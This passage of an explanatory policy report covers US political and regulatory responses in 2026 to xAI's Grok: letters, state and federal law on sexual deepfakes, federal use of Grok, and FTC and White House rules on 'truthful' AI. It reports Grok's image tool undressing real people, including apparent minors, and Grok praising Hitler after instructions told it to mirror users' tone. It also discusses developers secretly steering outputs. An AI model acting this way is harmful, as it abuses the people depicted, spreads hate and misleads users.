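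Mike Haridopolos, who chairs the Science Committee's space subcommittee, spoke directly after Friedman and was the only member to defend Musk. He said Musk was "literally on the front lines" because his Starlink satellites gave people in Iran access to information. He argued that this helped Jews, since Iran's government was their longtime enemy. He also thanked Musk for SpaceX, which he said had made America first in space again after years of relying on Russian rockets.

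This is somewhat relevant as a reply to Friedman on antisemitism, though it concerns what Musk does, not what Grok writes, and it has no bearing on the sexual images. It shows why Washington would find it hard to punish Musk as a supplier, since the government needs his rockets. The connection between the rockets and Grok became closer three weeks later, when SpaceX bought xAI.

### The letters and the missing Republicans

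Lofgren told the hearing that she wanted Republicans to join her in investigating the matter. She had shown Babin her letter to Musk the day before. She and eleven other Democrats sent the letter on 16 January. No Republican signed it, although Lofgren told NOTUS that she had invited every Republican on the committee to do so.

The signers called Musk's response "unserious" because he had joked about wanting a picture of himself in a bikini. They repeated Lofgren's charge that he had turned the abuse into income, and said users could easily get around the subscription requirement.

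Lofgren blamed the Republicans' absence on loyalty, asking in a statement to NOTUS whether criticizing Musk was "tantamount to criticizing the President himself". Loyalty may well be part of the reason, but a letter that accused Musk of creating a revenue stream for child pornography was also unlikely to attract members of a party he had supported. Republicans could still have written a milder letter of their own.

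Their answers to the site's reporter suggest that they also disagreed about responsibility. Josh Hawley of Missouri, who is often hard on technology companies, wanted laws to deter people from making such images of minors. Asked if xAI should face consequences, he said, "Well, probably not", because he knew of no federal law it was breaking. Obernolte said that a good image model has to produce realistic pictures, asked where anyone would draw the line, and thought it was "more of a question of the intent". Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, who chairs the Energy and Commerce Committee, went furthest, saying that companies "absolutely" should not be creating images like that.

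In answer to Obernolte's question, a model can refuse to undress a real person in a photograph and still draw realistic people. X announced roughly that kind of restriction on the day of the hearing. His point about intent applies better to general image software than to a service that receives a written request, carries it out and publishes the result.

On 9 February, six Democratic senators led by Chris Van Hollen of Maryland wrote to Hegseth about the Pentagon's plans. In the letter, published by the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026), they asked whether his department had reviewed Grok's record before he made the announcement and whether it had compared Grok with other models. They also asked whether X or any other company would see what military staff typed into the chatbot, and what SpaceX, already a defence contractor, might learn now that it owned xAI. These questions were more practical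 than most at the hearing because they concerned risks to the government's own data. The senators asked for a reply by 2 March.

Ten days later Frank Pallone, Jan Schakowsky and Yvette Clarke, the senior Democrats on the Energy and Commerce Committee and two of its subcommittees, sent Musk the letter with the estimates. They asked when he had learned what users were doing, what safeguards Edit Image had at launch, how many images it had made and how many X had removed. Their deadline was 5 March.

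| Date in 2026 | From | To | Public reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 January | Lofgren and eleven House Democrats | Musk | None known |
| Early in the year | Public Citizen's coalition | OMB | None known |
| 9 February | Six Democratic senators | Hegseth | None known |
| 19 February | Three Energy and Commerce Democrats | Musk | None known |
| 8 April | Grassley | xAI | 22 April |

The only letter known to have received a public reply came from a Republican committee chairman. A minority party can ask questions but usually can't issue subpoenas, so Musk and Hegseth could ignore the Democrats without much risk, though they may have replied privately. The most useful answer would be the number of images Edit Image made, which xAI could count but outsiders have had to estimate.

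### California's investigation

California acted faster than anyone in Washington. On 14 January, while Kratsios was defending an order against state AI laws, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into whether and how xAI had broken state law. He said people had used the images "to harass people across the internet", AFP reported. Two days later he sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter. X had already announced new restrictions on the day the investigation opened, although NOTUS places that announcement after the letter.

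It is unclear whether Bonta's investigation has led to a lawsuit or settlement. The investigation is a good but limited example for the Democrats' argument against preemption. It shows a state acting against an AI company while federal agencies were publicly quiet. But a state can prosecute sexual abuse images under ordinary criminal and consumer law, which the administration says it wants to leave alone. The example would be stronger if the investigation depended on a law written specifically for AI.

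### Two federal laws on sexual deepfakes

The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. It also requires platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The criminal ban took effect immediately, but platforms had until 19 May 2026 to prepare for the removal requirement, so X was not yet bound by it when Kratsios cited the act four months earlier.

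Even if the duty had been in force, the act would have had two other limits. Victims have to find an image before they can request its removal, and by then thousands of people may have seen it. The act also covers only nudity and explicit sexual conduct. Many of Grok's images showed women in bikinis or underwear, and such pictures can be humiliating without being "intimate" in the legal sense.

This is also why Lofgren and Hawley could disagree about whether anyone had broken federal law. She said it "sure looks like" somebody had violated the laws on child sexual abuse material. Federal law covers realistic computer-made images of children only if they are sexually explicit, so whether a picture is illegal depends on what it shows. It is also unclear whether xAI itself would be liable. Websites are usually not responsible for what their users post, but xAI's own software made these images,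 and its own account often posted them.

The second measure, the DEFIANCE Act, would let victims sue the people who make and distribute sexually explicit deepfakes of them. The Senate passed it unanimously in January 2026, and its House sponsors, New York Democrat Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Florida Republican Laurel Lee, pressed Speaker Mike Johnson for a vote. According to NOTUS, the House had still not voted on it at the end of the month. Like any pending bill, it will lapse in early January 2027 if the House has not passed it.

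Unlike the Take It Down Act, the bill would give victims money from the person who harmed them, though that person may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay. The bill does not apply to AI developers, and Lee told NOTUS that what to require of them was "a real issue" for separate legislation. Neither the bill nor the Take It Down Act requires companies to build image tools that block these requests, as Minnesota's ban does. That requirement is presumably why xAI challenged the ban in court.

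### Grok in government in late 2026

Federal agencies still use Grok, and they use it much more widely than when Lofgren asked about it.

The first detailed evidence came from the lawsuit that the NAACP, a civil rights organization, had brought over pollution from xAI's gas turbines. In June the Justice Department defended the company with a sworn statement from Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, who said that Project Maven, the military's AI-assisted targeting programme, was using Grok. He said Maven had helped American forces strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours during the war with Iran, as AFP reported in Space War's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*. AFP quoted no explanation of what Grok contributed, and Maven had originally run on Anthropic's Claude, though Stanley credited the government version of Grok with "greatly increased operational efficiency".

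Hegseth's January promise took longer to fulfil for ordinary staff. The Pentagon announced only on 31 August that Grok and ChatGPT had joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, its general AI portal, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the portal serves three million military and civilian workers. The version of Grok on it is cleared for sensitive but unclassified work, according to *US Department Of War Deploys ChatGPT Mil, Grok For Government On GenAI.mil* (Free Press Journal, 2026).

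Besides offering Grok to other agencies, GSA runs America.gov, a chatbot that the White House launched on 29 September to answer the public's questions about government services, such as how to replace a Social Security card. The government's chief design officer, Joe Gebbia, said that Grok and Gemini power it, according to Scribner (2026), in *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website*. The site doesn't prominently identify the models. Its answers draw on about 29,000 government websites, and from 2027 people should be able to use it to apply for services such as Medicare and passports, according to Stan (2026), in *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics*.

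None of these systems is the image editor that caused the scandal, and there are no reports of anyone using them to make sexual images. There is no sign that any agency suspended Grok in January or made xAI fix the public version before giving the company more work. GSA's 42-cent offer expires in March 2027, when the agency will have to decide whether to renew it and xAI will have to decide what to charge.

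## What counts as a truthful or neutral AI answer

The administration judges AI by its truthfulness in two settings. In the December order, Trump told the Commerce Secretary to list state laws that require AI models "to alter their truthful outputs". In July 2025, he had ordered agencies to buy only language models that seek the truth and are ideologically neutral. At the January hearing, Foushee asked Kratsios what the test for state laws meant, and Friedman asked why agencies were buying Grok when it had praised Hitler.

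### Foushee's three questions

Foushee asked Kratsios what a truthful output was, what legal basis the administration had for determining the truth, and how he would determine it himself. She then asked whether the phrase covered only generative AI, which writes text or makes pictures, or also "classifiers used to detect breast cancer".

Kratsios referred Foushee to an OMB memo each time and added that he was "not familiar with the details of it". She yielded the rest of her time.

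Kratsios did not name the memo, but he almost certainly meant Vought's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which was not the policy Foushee had asked about. Russell Vought, OMB's director, sent it to agencies on 11 December, the day Trump signed the order on state laws. It carries out the July order and covers language models that agencies buy. It expressly excludes regulatory action "regarding non-agency uses of AI", which covers most of what state AI laws regulate, such as a private hospital's scanning software or a bank's lending model.

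This may have been an honest mix-up, since the two documents use similar language and came out on the same day. But the memo would not have helped her, because it neither defines a truthful output nor gives a method for determining the truth. Its only connection to state law is indirect. An agency that wants extra information may ask a vendor whether it changed the model to satisfy the rules of any other government, including a state's. The agency could learn that a company had adjusted a model for Colorado, but it would still have to work out whether the adjustment had made any answer false.

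### The FTC's draft

The closest thing to an official answer is the Federal Trade Commission's draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The statement was due on 11 March, but the commission did not publish the draft until 1 July, after a 2-0 vote. It accepted comments until 31 July. It is unclear whether the commission has adopted a final version.

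*FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, by the law firm Steptoe, gives the fullest account of the FTC's argument. The FTC starts from the idea that people use AI to get accurate predictions, recommendations and decisions. Companies encourage this by marketing AI as a way to solve problems, and one developer found that more than 90 percent of the time, consumers accepted its AI's outputs without checking them. The FTC concludes that a company that secretly steers its system towards some other goal is probably deceiving its customers. Its example is a developer that trains a model to distort its answers to factual questions to correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices".

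The FTC thinks steering can be deceptive even when a company does it to comply with a state law, according to a passage reproduced in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). But the FTC does not think hallucinations, the false statements that models make up, are illegal by themselves, because they come from technical limits rather than a decision to pursue another goal. A company that secretly adjusted its hiring tool would therefore be in more trouble than one whose chatbot invented a court ruling.

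The draft partly answers Foushee's last question. Because it covers predictions, it would presumably apply to a breast cancer classifier sold to consumers or doctors. It does much less to answer her first two questions. Sayyed (2026), in comments published by the think tank TechFreedom, objected that the FTC relied on an "undefined conception of 'accuracy'".

A company can avoid a deception charge by clearly telling users that its system puts another goal first, though boilerplate is unlikely to be enough. This is reasonable consumer protection, but it badly weakens the case for preemption. The FTC (2026) described a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme", but a developer can obey both governments if it can adjust its hiring model as a state requires and tell employers that it has done so. The International Center for Law &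 Economics, a research group, likewise told the FTC that state AI laws generally don't make it impossible to comply with the FTC Act.

The draft's main example, Colorado's AI law, was also out of date, because Polis had signed its replacement seven weeks earlier. The FTC objected that the law made companies avoid outputs that might lead to disparate impacts, meaning worse results for one group even if nobody intended them. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) explained that the new law drops the separate duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination and instead applies the state's existing discrimination laws to AI. The FTC knew about the revision and still named Colorado. It could argue that companies will keep adjusting their models to satisfy the older laws, but that is an objection to discrimination law in general rather than to AI regulation.

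EFF (2026), a digital rights group, argued that the draft policy statement would violate the First Amendment by making the FTC the judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough. The administration had made a similar complaint about states. EFF also called the draft a prior restraint, which usually means a government block on speech before anyone hears it. That seems too strong for a policy statement that doesn't bind anyone, but a company that received an FTC letter about its chatbot's politics might change the answers without waiting for a court.

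The FTC also has little case law to rely on. In March, TechFreedom (2026) noted that none of the commission's consumer protection cases involving AI appeared to have produced a decision on the merits. Earlier policy statements had summarized settled law, but very little existed in this area.

### A hiring model with two cut-offs

Suppose an employer gives a model applications from 100 men and 100 women. The model scores each applicant from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to do the job well and recommends everyone who scores at least 70. It recommends 60 of the men and 36 of the women.

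The women's rate is 0.6 of the men's. Under the four-fifths guideline, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is generally a sign that a selection method may be discriminating. A low ratio doesn't prove discrimination, and the employer can still defend the model by showing that its scores are relevant to the job. To reach 0.8 and still recommend 60 men, the model would have to recommend 48 women, twelve more than before.

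| Cut-off | Men recommended | Women recommended | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 for everyone | 60 | 36 | 0.6 |
| 70 for men, 64 for women | 60 | 48 | 0.8 |
| 60 for everyone | 80 | 64 | 0.8 |

With separate cut-offs, a woman who scores 65 gets a recommendation and a man with the same score doesn't. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores for men and women on employment tests, so a state couldn't lawfully require them, whatever the FTC decides about deception. Lowering the cut-off for everyone avoids that problem, but the employer then has 144 people to consider instead of 96. If the scores predict job performance, the extra 48 will be weaker candidates on average.

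Someone who agrees with the FTC would say that the model gave its best estimate of who would do well and that the state pressured the company to hide it. On this view, the employer paid for a list of the best applicants and got one that also served the state's goal of equal results.

The other side thinks the original scores may have been wrong. Perhaps the model learned from past decisions by the employer's managers, who marked down anyone with a gap in their CV. More women than men take time off to raise children, so the model would give women lower scores even if gaps had nothing to do with how well people worked. Removing the gaps from the data would raise the women's scores and make the predictions more accurate.

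The employer could test these explanations by hiring some of the twelve women who scored between 64 and 69. If they did as well as men who scored above 70, the model had underrated them and the change corrected an error. If they did only as well as men who scored in the same range, their scores were accurate, and recommending them while rejecting those men gave up some accuracy for more equal results. The test could still mislead, because the managers who rate the new employees might share the prejudices of those whose decisions trained the model.

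Both sides in the FTC's consultation went further than this allows. The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026) and 20 colleagues argued that AI is not neutral to begin with, since companies shape a model's answers through their choice of data and training. That is right, and it is a good reply to the idea that a state law interferes with some natural, truthful output. But they also claimed that none of the adjustments companies make to obey discrimination law reduces accuracy, which can't be true of every adjustment. The FTC's assumption that such adjustments suppress accuracy has the opposite problem. (None of the eleven Republicans who had signed the attorneys general's letter against a federal ban in November 2025 signed this one.)

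The attorneys general cited good real examples. One was a genetic risk tool that worked less well for patients who weren't white because it was trained mostly on white people's data. Better data would make such a tool fairer and more accurate. They also cited a company that paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle a federal case over software that automatically rejected applicants above a certain age.

Their most awkward example for the administration is a February 2026 settlement between Trump's own Justice Department and a company over AI-generated job advertisements that excluded American workers. The department evidently accepts that a company must sometimes change what its AI produces to obey discrimination law. It could reply that those advertisements explicitly excluded people, whereas it objects to liability for unintended disparities. That distinction is real, but it concerns which kinds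 of discrimination the law should punish, and calling an output "truthful" doesn't settle that question.

### Facts, predictions and rankings

The word "truthful" fits some outputs much better than others. If the hiring model reports that an applicant has a nursing licence, the statement is true or false and anyone can check it. If a state law made the model misreport whether the applicant had a licence, all of the administration's criticism of that law would be justified.

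If a model gives an applicant an 80 percent chance of doing well, her later performance can't prove that prediction wrong, because even with a good model, about one in five such applicants will do badly. But if the model gives 100 applicants that score and only 50 do well, it is inaccurate. A developer can measure this without deciding what the truth was about any one applicant on the day she applied.

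A ranking also depends on what the employer wants. One employer might care most about speed and another about experience, so they could rank the same applicants differently without either being wrong. The cut-off depends on how many people the employer has time to interview and how much it minds missing a good applicant.

Lowering the cut-off from 70 to 60 changes none of the facts or predictions, so a law that leads an employer to lower it does not seem to alter a truthful output. The administration would have a better case against a law that made a developer add ten points to every woman's score regardless of the evidence, because employers would mistake the new scores for genuine predictions.

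Foushee's breast cancer example works the same way. A classifier estimates the likelihood that a scan shows a tumour, and somebody has to decide how high that estimate must be before a doctor takes another look. A lower threshold finds more cancers but causes more false alarms. A state that required a lower threshold might be making a bad medical decision, but it would not be making the classifier's estimates false.

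Colorado's old law, the administration's main example, could have led developers to change scores or cut-offs, but it did not require models to present particular claims as fact. The administration's test seems most convincing for laws with such a requirement, but the administration has not shown that any state has passed one.

### The rule for AI that agencies buy

Trump signed the other order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025, the day the White House published the AI Action Plan. The order aims to keep agencies from buying models that incorporate "ideological biases or social agendas", including diversity, equity and inclusion, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025).

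The order sets two principles for language models. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and indicate uncertainty when the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be nonpartisan, and its developer must not intentionally build partisan judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A disclosed slant can also be acceptable under the FTC's draft.

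Truthfulness and neutrality can conflict. If someone asks who won the 2020 presidential election, the truthful answer is Joe Biden, but many of Trump's supporters would call that answer partisan. A model that gave both sides equal weight would look more neutral but be less accurate.

Vought told agencies how to check a model, and most of the evidence comes from the company selling it. The vendor must supply four things:

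- its policy on acceptable use
- a summary of the model, the system or its data, which often covers training, known risks and test scores
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

An agency may ask for more, such as the hidden instructions that tell a model how to respond, or the results of the vendor's own bias tests. One such test compares the model's answers to pairs of political questions. The vendor might ask for the best case for raising the minimum wage, then the best case against it, and check whether the two answers are equally thorough. Vought set no passing score for any of these tests and did not require agencies to run their own.

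This is fairly light regulation. It suits a government that wants to buy AI quickly, and it saves small vendors some money. But an agency could follow every step without asking the model any questions.

Agencies must put the principles into new contracts and should, where practicable, add them to existing ones before any extension. If a vendor violates the principles and refuses to fix the problem, the agency can end the contract. The rule isn't binding for national security systems, and the memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB renews it.

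### Grok's praise of Hitler

In early July 2025, Musk announced that xAI had "improved Grok significantly". Within days, a user on X asked the chatbot which twentieth-century figure would best deal with an account that had celebrated deaths in the Texas floods. Grok answered, "Adolf Hitler, no question." Friedman read this aloud at the January hearing, along with posts in which Grok remarked on activists' "Ashkenazi surnames" and mocked Israel over the Holocaust.

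xAI apologized on X on 12 July. It blamed an update to the code behind Grok's account on X, not the underlying model, and said the faulty version had run for 16 hours. The update had restored old instructions telling Grok to match the tone of the posts it was answering and not to be afraid of offending people who were politically correct. Grok had then copied extremist views from users, according to the company, which removed the instructions. Musk said Grok had been too eager to please.

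This explanation is plausible, and it makes the posts weaker evidence about the version that federal workers use, which can run on different instructions. But xAI is still responsible for the posts because the instructions were its own. Friedman also quoted a Grok response that said "Elon's recent tweaks just dialed down the woke filters". Chatbots' descriptions of their own settings are unreliable, but this one was close to the company's account.

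Friedman accepted that Musk had a right to put his ideology into his AI. She asked Kratsios whether it was appropriate to reward such companies with federal partnerships that would embed their ideologies in the government. He replied that he wasn't familiar with the decisions to buy Grok, and that agencies buying language models now had to follow OMB's policy. The policy was relevant this time, but he didn't say whether Grok met it, and its exemption for national security systems covers some of the Pentagon work she was asking about.

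Friedman and Trump both think that developers can build their political views into a model and that users may mistake the result for fact. The FTC's draft would also cover a developer that secretly steered a model towards its own policy preferences, whether those were Musk's or those of the "woke" companies the administration usually has in mind.

Kratsios had been more forthcoming in September 2025, when Senator Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat, questioned him at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing. According to her office's *During Rosen Questioning, Trump Administration Refuses to Directly Commit to Not Using*, Rosen had led a bipartisan letter to xAI about the antisemitic posts, and the company had answered none of the letter's questions. She also cited a Wired report that the White House had pressured GSA to approve Grok.

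Rosen asked Kratsios to commit to keeping agencies from using AI that promotes antisemitic conspiracy theories and hate speech. He committed to carrying out the July order so that the models agencies bought would be "truth-seeking and accurate". She said this wasn't an answer. He replied that they were talking about the same thing, because her examples "obviously aren't truth-seeking and accurate".

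Here Kratsios judged particular outputs against the standard, which he would not do for Foushee or Friedman four months later. But a hateful answer is not necessarily inaccurate. An antisemitic conspiracy theory makes false claims, so it fails the truth-seeking principle. Grok's choice of Hitler was a repulsive opinion, and the neutrality rule forbids only partisan judgments that developers build in intentionally. According to xAI, nobody had intended this one. An agency could reasonably refuse to use a chatbot that praises Hitler, but the rule supports that refusal less directly than Kratsios suggested.

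It is unclear whether any agency has published a test of Grok against the two principles. GSA tested Grok for bias before offering it to agencies, but that was before OMB explained how to apply the July order, and OMB's memo doesn't require agencies to publish their findings. xAI blamed the Hitler posts on Grok's instructions, so an agency worried about a repeat would want to see the instructions for the government version. The memo allows agencies to ask for them but doesn't require it.
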